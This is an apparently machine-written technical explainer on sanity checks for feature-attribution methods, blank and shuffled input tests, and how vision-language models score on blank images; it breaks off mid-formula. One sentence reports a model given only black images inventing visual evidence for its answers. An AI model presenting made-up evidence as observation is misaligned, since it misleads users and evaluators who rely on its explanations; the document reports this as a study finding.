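# Blank-input and perturbation tests of attribution methods

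## What attribution methods compute and what a sanity check asks

An attribution method is a procedure for explaining an individual output of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of the input a score for how much that feature contributed to the output. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and a high score means that the pixel pushed the model towards its answer. The full set of scores for one input is an attribution map. It is often called a saliency map, and for images it is usually drawn as a heatmap.

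In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied an attribution method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and suggested that specialists could use the resulting maps to decide borderline grades. A map that would look the same whatever the network had learned is useless for this purpose, however sensible it looks.

A sanity check tests for failures of this sort. The tester picks a property that any usable attribution method must have, changes the input or the model, and compares the maps from before and after the change. Researchers have blanked all or part of the input, changed a parameter in a network whose workings they already knew, and replaced a model's weights with random numbers.

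### Models and maps

A trained model is a function f(x; w), where x = (x₁, …, x_d) is a list of d input features and w are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier has one output per class, but an attribution map concerns one output at a time, so f here is a single number, such as the score for "dog". The map is a list of d numbers, one per feature.

This set-up doesn't determine the d scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are d unknown scores and only one prediction for them to account for, so infinitely many maps fit. Every method therefore needs another rule for dividing the credit.

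### Four methods with formulas

The simplest rule is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves slightly and the other features stay put. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the value of the feature:

(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient and gradient times input measure different things, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows with an example. Suppose a model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital of $115,000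 consists of $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. Gradient times input gives those two figures, so it ranks the first investment above the second, the reverse of the gradient's ranking.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs a baseline x′: a reference input that stands for "nothing present", often a black image. Its formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

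As α runs from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that feature i travels. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up the gradient at points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. The scores also satisfy completeness, which means they add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

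Occlusion uses no gradients at all. It replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the difference:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

This takes one run of the model per feature, which is slow on large images, so practitioners often cover a whole patch at a time.

### A worked example with two features

The model f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ outputs 2 − 3 = −1 at the input x = (1, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

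The gradient is (2, −1), the two weights. Gradient times input is (1 × 2, 3 × −1) = (2, −3). For integrated gradients, the gradient is the same at every point of the line, so its average is also (2, −1), and multiplying by the distances 1 and 3 gives (2, −3). For occlusion, setting x₁ to zero changes the output from −1 to −3, so the score for x₁ is −1 − (−3) = 2. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from −1 to 2, so the score for x₂ is −1 − 2 = −3. The scores from each of the last three methods add up to −1, the output, while the gradient's scores add up to 1, which has no particular meaning.

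Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same attributions on any linear model when the baseline is zero.

Now change the weights and leave the input alone.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output at (1, 3) | Gradient | Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | −1 | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
| (2, 1) | 5 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
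| (−4, 1) | −1 | (−4, 1) | (−4, 3) |

From the first row to the second, only the weight on x₂ changes, and the only score that changes is that of x₂, which switches sign. A heatmap that showed only magnitudes would look the same in both rows, even though the output changes from −1 to 5. In the third row, both scores differ from those in the first, although the output at this input is −1 in both rows. The map depends on how the model uses the features, which can't be determined from a single output value.

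Adding a constant to the function, as in f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 5, raises every output by 5 but leaves all four maps unchanged. That seems right, since the 5 does not come from either feature.

The methods can give different scores when the model is non-linear. Much of the difference comes from ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give the feature a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as an error, because the feature is responsible for the whole output. Integrated gradients averages the slope between x = 0 and x = 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over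 the second, and gives 2 × ½ = 1. Occlusion also gives 1. The flat stretch is an example of saturation, where small changes to the input have almost no effect on the output.

Other disagreements between methods involve no error. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take f(x) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the output evenly between the features, giving (½, ½). Occlusion measures how much the output falls when each feature is removed, giving (1, 1), because removing either one makes the product zero. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Anyone testing a method therefore usually has no known correct map to compare its output with.

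### Three methods for deep networks

Three more methods rely on the internal structure of a neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards one layer at a time. It divides the amount assigned to each unit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and is designed to keep the total constant down to the input. There are several versions of the dividing rule, and the choice can greatly affect the resulting attributions.

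Guided backpropagation computes a gradient with an altered backward pass. At every ReLU it sets the backward signal to zero if that signal is negative or if the ReLU was off for this input. The map therefore shows only what raises the output, and Wang and colleagues list the omission of negative influence as a clear drawback.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process an image into stacks of coarse grids, with each grid responding to some visual pattern. It takes the last stack, multiplies each grid by the gradient of the class score averaged over that grid, adds the grids up and drops negative values. The result is a blurry heatmap of regions. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies this heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

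### Why a plausible picture is no evidence

With no answer key, people tend to judge maps by looking at them. If the map for "dog" highlights the dog, the method seems to work. Ancona and colleagues objected that this favours methods that match the viewer's expectations over those that follow the network more closely. The viewer may also be wrong about what the network uses. In one image of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients gave high scores to the leaf as well as the insect, and a network that has seen many butterflies on leaves might well use the leaf.

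Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a good-looking attribution map proves little about the classifier. They used several methods to make maps for an image classifier, Inception v3, on three photographs, and compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing routine that marks sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector needs no training and takes only the picture as input, so its output cannot depend on the classifier. Yet the edge images looked strikingly like some of the attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. In places the edges even fell on the features that a viewer would expect the classifier to use.

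A viewer who wants to know why the model answered "bird" is satisfied by an outline of the bird. Adebayo and colleagues call this danger confirmation bias. They also erased everything except the edges from an input image and recomputed the maps. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones.

Methods that multiply by the input have a related weakness. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, describes the input term in gradient times input as a filter that does not depend on the model. A digit on a black background will look like a digit in the attribution map for almost any gradient, because the gradient at every black pixel is multiplied by zero.

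The two-feature model can illustrate the edge-detector problem. A fake method that ignores the weights and returns a copy of the input, (1, 3), ranks x₂ above x₁. With the weights (2, −1), occlusion gives the same ranking by magnitude, with 3 for x₂ and 2 for x₁, so the ranking doesn't show which method used the model. With the weights (−4, 1), occlusion ranks x₁ first, with 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, but the fake method still returns (1, 3).

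An attribution map that looks like the edges in an image may still be faithful, because the classifier may use those edges. Looking at one map cannot settle whether it is faithful, which is why sanity checks compare maps under controlled changes.

### When the map should change and when it should not

Some sanity checks change the model's function and require the map to change with it. What a model has learned is stored in its weights. If a tester alters the weights so that the output depends on the features differently, but the map barely changes, then the map cannot reflect what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea, one with random weights and one with a model trained on shuffled labels.

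Other checks change a detail that doesn't affect the model's outputs and require the map to stay the same. The best-known such requirement is implementation invariance, which says that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should get identical maps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states this as a requirement that the map depend only on the mathematical function from inputs to outputs. This matters in practice because training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and the explanation should not depend on which weights training produced.

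Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of small networks on which to try this:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. Along the line from a zero baseline to this input, the gradient of both networks is (0, 0) on the first half and (1, −1) on the second, so integrated gradients gives (3 × ½, 1 × −½) = (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP gives two different maps because it works through the internal layers, which differ between the networks.

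A tester can also change how the input is encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, started with a network that reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network with the same weights, adjusting the first layer's biases (the constants it adds) to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks give the same output for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation each produced the same maps for both networks, while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different ones.

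The two-feature model shows why. If we subtract 1 from both features, (1, 3) becomes (0, 2). Adding 1 to the model's output to compensate gives f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, which keeps the output at −1 and the gradient at (2, −1). But gradient times input changes from (2, −3) to (0, −2), as do integrated gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline, so the first feature loses its whole score only because its zero point moved.

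Kindermans and colleagues count this as misleading attribution, but there is a fair defense of integrated gradients. In the recoded digits, zero is the value of a white pixel, so a baseline of zero now means a white image instead of a black one, and a different comparison may well give different scores. If the baseline moves with the data, to (−1, −1) in the example, the scores return to (2, −3). Likewise, the researchers found that integrated gradients passed on the digits when the baseline was the black image in either coding. It failed again when they shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern, which then appeared in the map. So the result is perhaps best read as a warning about baselines. Integrated gradients produces scores relative to a baseline, and a reader who does not know the baseline can easily misread the map. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so the objection seems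 harder to answer for that method.

Each type of check is of little use without the other, because a method that ignores the network can pass one of them. An edge detector gives identical maps for two networks that compute the same function, but only because its output depends on the input image alone. A random number generator gives a new map when the weights change, but only because it gives a new map on every run.

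### What a failure proves and what a pass leaves open

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, calls a map faithful if it identifies all image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Faithful maps must therefore respond to relevant changes in the function, and a sanity check tests only this much weaker property. A map that does not respond is unfaithful, but responding is not enough to make a map faithful.

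A failure can show what a method misses. In the network f above, the gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −1), so the output falls as x₂ rises. Guided backpropagation discards the negative backward signal that reaches x₂, so it gives x₂ a score of zero at this and every other input. This example is enough to show that its maps cannot identify the features that lower an output.

The failure rules out particular uses of the method. According to Adebayo and colleagues, if a method's maps stay the same under some change, users can safely reject the method for tasks that depend on that change. A method that ignores the weights can't help debug a model, but it might still show something about the architecture, which they allow could be enough for some purposes. The task matters because users want different things from a map. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe that the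 field has no consensus on what the maps are for, and they separate the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". A map could help answer one of these questions but not the other.

Passing these checks does not show that an attribution method is good. Suppose a method takes the gradient of the two-feature model and swaps the scores, so that x₁ gets −1 and x₂ gets 2. This is a bad method because it credits each feature with the other's influence. Yet it passes every check described so far, since its scores change whenever the weights change, it gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function, and recoding the input does not affect it. A different check catches the error. If the weight on x₂ is set to zero, x₂ no longer affects the output, but the swapped map still gives it a score of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues have an axiom that rules this out. More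 checks will catch more bad methods, but Wang and colleagues caution that even the standard list of axioms may not be sufficient to make an explanation meaningful or useful.

Studies that take the distinction seriously report other evidence alongside the sanity check. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) does this for a hand-sign classifier. Grad-CAM maps lost their focus on the hand when the researchers randomised the classifier's top layers, as desired. To choose between Grad-CAM and the related Grad-CAM++, the researchers used 200 test images to measure how the classifier's confidence changed as they removed or restored pixels. Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps, focused tightly on the fingers, but did worse on every measure. When the researchers kept only the region it highlighted, the classifier's confidence fell by 97.4% on average.

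## Replacing the whole input with a blank

The simplest way to change an input is to erase all of it. The tester computes the attribution map for a real input, such as a photograph of a dog. The tester then sets every feature to one value, which turns the photograph solid black, grey or white, computes the map again with the same model, and compares the two maps. Both maps must explain the same output, such as the score for "dog", even if the model scores another class higher on the blank. Because the blank contains no dog, any dog visible in the second map did not come from the input.

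This test catches very few faulty methods. A method that always highlights the centre of the frame would fail, since its maps for the original and blank inputs would be identical. But an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, would pass because a uniform image has no edges. For several common methods, the result follows from the formula, without running a model.

### What the formulas return at zero

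Suppose the blank sets every feature to 0. Three of the formulas then give:

gradient × input: 0 × ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

integrated gradients, zero baseline: (0 − 0) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα = 0

occlusion to zero: f(0) − f(0) = 0

In the last line, occlusion replaces a zero with a zero, so both runs of the model have the same input. All three results hold for any weights, trained or random. A tester who watches a detailed map of a dog turn into a blank heatmap has learned that the software multiplies and subtracts correctly, and nothing about the model. (Rounding very small scores can also produce a blank heatmap.)

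The model's output can be nonzero even when the map is all zeros. At (0, 0), the model 2x₁ − x₂ + 5 outputs 5, but all three methods still give (0, 0). An image classifier likewise produces a score for every class when its input is black, and these maps can't explain any of those scores. This is consistent with completeness, because the input and the baseline are now the same point, so there is no difference in output to divide among the inputs.

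The plain gradient of a linear model fails the test as stated, because it is the model's list of weights at every input. For example, 2x₁ − x₂ has the gradient (2, −1) at both (1, 3) and (0, 0). Yet (2, −1) is correct at the blank, because raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to the output wherever x₁ starts. The other three methods pass, even though their maps of the blank would be the same for any model.

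In a non-linear network, the gradient on a blank can mislead in the other direction, by being zero even though the network uses its inputs. For example, the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) has the gradient (1, −1) at (3, 1). At (0, 0), the outer ReLU receives −1 and is off, so the gradient is (0, 0).

Grad-CAM does not multiply by the input, but its result on a blank is also largely predictable. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a uniform image produces uniform activation grids, except near the borders. The heatmap is a weighted sum of these grids, so it is nearly flat whatever the weights are.

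### White, grey and black blanks

A blank input can have a value other than zero, and an all-zero input may not be black if the images have been normalised. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, normalise their images with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If the raw pixels run from 0 to 1, black becomes −1 and white becomes 1, so a zero baseline is a middle-grey image.

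The two-feature model shows how much the colour matters. Let 0 be black, 2 grey and 4 white, and keep the baseline black.

| Input | Output of 2x₁ − x₂ | Gradient | Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, (1, 3) | −1 | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Grey, (2, 2) | 2 | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |
| White, (4, 4) | 4 | (2, −1) | (8, −4) |

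For a linear model, integrated gradients gives feature i the score wᵢ × (b − x′ᵢ), where b is the value of the blank and x′ᵢ is the baseline. The scores on a blank are the weights multiplied by the difference between two colours the tester chose. If we swap the colours, so that the blank is black and the baseline white, every sign flips and the map becomes (−8, 4).

A white blank with a black baseline at least makes the map depend on the model. With the weights (−4, 1), the map is (−16, 4) instead of (8, −4). But these scores only show how each input contributes to the change in output between a black sheet and a white one, which people rarely want to know.

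### Features that equal the baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) also produces misleading scores on real inputs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level is 0 and the baseline is also 0, integrated gradients gives blood sugar a score of 0, even though that reading would be fatal.

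For example, let the risk be ReLU(1 − x), where x = 1 is a normal level. At x = 0 the risk is 1, and the slope between 0 and 1 is −1. The score at x = 0 is (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 with a baseline of 0, but (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, the whole risk, with a baseline of 1.

The same thing happens to colours in images. Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to Inception V4, an image classifier, and the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. If the baseline is another colour, the method gives no credit to pixels of that colour instead. They add that this is part of what a baseline means, since a missing feature should get no credit. But it is hard to find a value that stands for "missing", and 0 clearly doesn't for blood sugar.

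Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives to a blank baseline, each with a drawback, and did not say which was best. One is the image farthest from the input within the valid range of pixel values, but it contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Expected gradients averages over many baselines, usually real training examples, but needs more samples to converge.

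Expected gradients can give a nonzero map for a zero blank. For a linear model, the score of feature i is its weight wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the feature's average training value. If the training average were (2, 1), the model 2x₁ − x₂ would give the blank (0, 0) the scores (−4, 1). These sum to −3, because the output on the blank is 3 lower than on an average training input.

### Moving the zero point

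Since these results depend on where zero lies, a tester can move zero and see how they change. Kindermans and colleagues ran this constant-shift test on handwritten digits. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where b is its bias. Adding a constant list of numbers m to the input raises this by w·m, and replacing the bias with b − w·m cancels the increase exactly.

For the model f = 2x₁ − x₂, adding 1 to both features raises the output by 2 − 1 = 1. The compensated model is f′ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1.

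| | Original coding, f | Shifted coding, f′ |
|---|---|---|
| Real input | (1, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Output | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (2, −3) | (4, −4) |
| The old black input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input there | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |

Under gradient times input, x₂ outweighs x₁ in the original coding, but the two tie in the shifted coding. The shift also changes the result of the blanking test, as the last row shows. The black image has a map of zeros in the original coding and a map equal to the weights in the shifted coding, although the model's output is the same for both.

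Kindermans and colleagues also showed that a shift can produce a map of the attacker's choosing. If s is the desired map, the shift to add is

mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ

because multiplying the gradient by xᵢ + mᵢ then gives sᵢ. To get the map (10, 10) at (1, 3), the shift is (10/2 − 1, 10/(−1) − 3) = (4, −13). The input becomes (5, −10), the compensating constant is −21, and the output is still 10 + 10 − 21 = −1. Gradient times input duly returns (10, 10).

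The researchers did this with a hand-drawn cat, limiting the shift to ±0.3 so the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with either a zero or a black baseline. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the training data. Adding a constant does not change that covariance.

An attacker would need control of both the preprocessing and the biases, so the example shows that such manipulation is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. Someone would notice the cat in an image, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about audio and language, where a misleading map might look like any other.

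How pixel brightness is coded as numbers also affects attributions when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs and placed a translucent watermark on some of the photographs. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class, and in another it appeared on half of each. Attribution methods gave the watermark substantially less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels.

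The classifiers trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer helped predict the class. Yet the maps barely reflected this reliance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variance in the importance given to that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues used absolute scores, so they would have missed a change of sign, but a user looking for a shortcut in an ordinary heatmap would face the same problem.

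### Shuffling the pixels

Another way to destroy an image is to shuffle its pixels. Shuffling keeps every pixel value but discards the arrangement, so methods that multiply by the input no longer return zeros automatically. Cedro and Chlebus did this with 32 pet photographs for each of three training runs. They computed maps for the original and shuffled images and measured the L2 distance between the maps (the square root of the sum of squared differences).

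They compared five methods. Saliency is the size of the gradient. GradientSHAP is related to integrated gradients but uses several baselines and adds noise. Feature permutation swaps 16 × 16 pixel patches between images and measures the effect on performance. The networks below include ResNets, which are convolutional, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other.

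| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50, trained from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ViT-B/16, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.082 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Feature permutation | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

Cedro and Chlebus interpret the low distances as low sensitivity and conclude that most gradient-based maps change only slightly when the spatial structure is removed. They also see a benefit from pretraining on a large image collection, since the distance for saliency rises from 0.003 to 0.082.

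Both readings depend on the scale of the scores. If every score in both maps were ten times larger, the distance would be ten times larger too, with no change in what the maps show. Unless the maps are on a common scale, we can't conclude from 0.082 for Grad-CAM and 0.003 for integrated gradients which method responds more to shuffling. The 0.000 for Grad-CAM on the transformer could mean stable maps or tiny scores. The distance between the maps of two different, unshuffled photographs would be a useful reference.

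Even on a common scale, a large distance would not show that a method uses the model. Suppose shuffling turns the input (1, 3) into (3, 1). The output of a fake method that just copies its input changes by √8 ≈ 2.8, while the gradient of the model 2x₁ − x₂ is (2, −1) for both inputs and does not change at all.

### Accuracy on blank inputs

Blanking the input tells us more about the model than about the attribution map. If a model correctly answers a question about an X-ray when a grey rectangle has replaced the X-ray, the answer cannot depend on the X-ray. This matters most for vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text, because the model may be able to infer the answer from the question alone.

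Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so if the question stays fixed and the blank is the baseline, the scores of all the pixels add up to f(image) − f(blank). Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.82 with the X-ray and 0.80 with the blank. The pixel scores then add up to only 0.02. A heatmap whose colours are rescaled to fill the full range could still look as vivid as one for a model whose probability rose from 0.10 with the blank to 0.82 with the X-ray. Running the model once on the blank and printing the result beside the heatmap would reveal the difference.

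Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *Mirage*. They removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without the images, each model kept an average of 70–80% of its original accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Guessing inflates that ratio. A model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with the images and 50% by guessing without them has a ratio of 71%, even though it got no information from the text. Asadi and colleagues have stronger evidence from another experiment, in which they trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. So the wording of those questions contains strong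 clues, though this doesn't prove that the other models were using them.

Other researchers subtract instead of dividing. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) defines the Blank Drop as accuracy on real images minus accuracy on blank ones. On its medical questions, every model's confidence interval for the drop included zero. A drop near zero is ambiguous because a model that guesses in both conditions would also have one.

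Results vary greatly between benchmarks. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), images added 1.2 percentage points to accuracy on the medical questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. In the same study, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46.1%). Five models guessing independently at random would get at least one correct answer on 76% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75⁵), so the 46.1% is not a reliable estimate of how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

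A blank score therefore needs a comparison with simple guessing strategies. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 57.5% on questions about whether a finding is present, while always answering "No" would have scored 52.0%. A system that used only the image reached 72.2%. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), accuracy without images fell close to chance, and one medical model almost always chose "no pathology seen", which is correct only for healthy patients. By contrast, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found above-chance accuracy from the answer options alone, which suggests that their wording contains clues.

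A benchmark can be designed so that the score from guessing is known in advance. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs images for which the same question has opposite answers. Without the images, the two requests are identical, so a model that gives the same valid answer to both gets exactly one right. Five models therefore scored exactly 50% on grey images.

The same study shows why a missing image is a poor substitute for a blank one. In one condition, GPT-4o gave answers outside the required format in 380 of 384 cases when it had no image. Its accuracy with real images was 65.6 points higher than with no image but only 15.6 points higher than with a grey one. Most of the 65.6-point gap came from replies in the wrong format.

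*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) used SmolVLM, a small model, to choose actions from views of a road. SmolVLM kept the same action on 90.3% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the view, but on only 9.7% when the image was removed. A tester who had only removed the image would have concluded that SmolVLM's actions depended heavily on what the image showed.

The type of blank matters less in some settings. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models, got results within 2% of each other from white images and random noise. But in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), the model Ovis2-8B scored 48.4% on one task with no image and 0% with an empty one. GPT-4o scored 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with an empty one and 26.6% with an unrelated picture. An unrelated picture can mislead a model, so using one does not measure the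 effect of removing information. The prompt also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly when they told a model the image was missing and asked it to guess.

Comparing individual answers also requires repeat runs on the same image, because some models change their answers from run to run. In the road study, two runs of Kimi K3 on the same real image agreed on 20.8% of frames. Its answers on blank and real images agreed at a similar rate, 22.9%. Without the repeat runs, that low agreement would look like strong reliance on the image.

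If a model gives the same answer after the image is blanked, it did not need the image for that answer. It may still have used the image when it had one, since two sources of evidence can support the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as a proxy, because reliance on text can't be observed from the output alone. A model's own explanation doesn't establish whether it used the image either. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given only black images made up visual evidence to support the statements it had to judge.

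If a model's accuracy instead collapses on blank inputs, the model needs the image, but the test doesn't show how much of the image it needs. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks, and all of them fell to near chance without the image. Yet on questions about whether an object is present, two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy when the researchers discarded a random 75% of the image tokens, the units in which the language part of the model receives the picture.

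## Blanking part of an input and comparing the scores

A tester can blank only some of the features and compare the change in the output with those features' scores. A feature whose blanking changes the output should have a nonzero score, and a feature that can never change the output should have a score of zero. An edge detector passed the test that blanks the whole image, but it can fail both of these requirements. It gives a score of zero to a smooth patch of sky even if the classifier uses it, and nonzero scores to outlines even if the classifier ignores them.

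### Sensitivity-n and the XRAI check

Ancona and colleagues defined a strict form of the nonzero requirement, called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the change in the output from blanking all n together. With n = 1, each score must equal the change from blanking that feature alone, which is the formula for occlusion. With n equal to the number of features, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the blank, which is completeness. For the linear model 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 3), the map (2, −3) satisfies both.

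Testers don't expect an exact match on a real network, so they draw random sets of pixels and calculate the correlation between the summed scores and the output changes. The correlations are low even for recent methods. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, ran the test on a ResNet-50 classifier with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The plain gradient scored −0.004, integrated gradients scored 0.020, and their own method, Reveal-IG, scored the highest at 0.080.

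Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, asked for much less. XRAI is an attribution method that adds up integrated-gradients scores over regions of an image, and its developers proposed a sanity check alongside it. The check rests on an axiom called Perturbation-ε:

attr(xᵢ) ≥ ε × Δy

Here Δy is the drop in the output when the tester sets xᵢ to 0 (negative if the output rises), and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Sensitivity-1 requires the two sides to be equal with ε = 1. When ε is very small, the axiom only requires some credit for a feature that matters.

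As written, the inequality suits features that raise the output. In 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 3), the feature x₂ has Δy = −3 and a correct score of −3, but −3 is less than ε × −3 for any ε below 1. For features that lower the output, it makes more sense to compare absolute values.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tried the axiom on artificial images with two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. They drew random outputs between 0 and 0.5 for the points of a 20 × 20 grid, set the output at (127, 127) to 1, and joined the points into a smooth surface. A small change to either pixel at the peak makes the output drop sharply, so both pixels should get some credit on every such surface.

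The gradient fails because it is zero at the peak of a smooth surface. Gradient times input also fails, because it multiplies 127 by that zero. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it can't give zero to both pixels when the outputs at the peak and the baseline differ. But on some of the random surfaces, it gave zero to one of them.

A small function shows how this can happen. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂(4 − 3x₁). At (1, 1) the output is 1, and blanking either feature reduces it to 0, so both are essential. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ = x₂ = α, the slope with respect to x₁ is 4α − 6α². This is positive for the first two-thirds of the line and negative for the last third, and the two parts cancel exactly:

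IG₁ = ∫₀¹ (4α − 6α²) dα = 2 − 2 = 0

IG₂ = ∫₀¹ (4α − 3α²) dα = 2 − 1 = 1

Integrated gradients therefore gives all the credit to x₂, although the output needs x₁ just as much.

Kapishnikov and colleagues complain that the score of an important pixel depends on the network's behavior far from the input. Two networks that behave identically around a photograph could still get different maps because they differ along the path to the baseline. Murphy and Shrestha isolated this effect in 2026 by moving a bump in a two-feature function around a circle, always well away from the input. The integrated-gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input. Reveal-IG, which averages the model's output over noisy versions of the input and gradually reduces the noise, weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

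XRAI addresses this by scoring regions instead of pixels. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the integrated-gradients scores for "cat" were positive at some pixels and negative at others on both animals, but their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

### Features that cannot change the output

To test the opposite direction, we need a feature that we know to be irrelevant, and ordinary photographs don't come with one. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, used the network itself to manufacture one. They began with an image of random noise and optimised two patches of pixels while the weights of the network stayed fixed. One patch raised the output for some class a. The other, the null patch, raised the output for a different class b, under a penalty for any effect on class a:

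(f_a(both patches) − f_a(class-a patch only))² + (f_a(null patch only) − f_a(noise only))²
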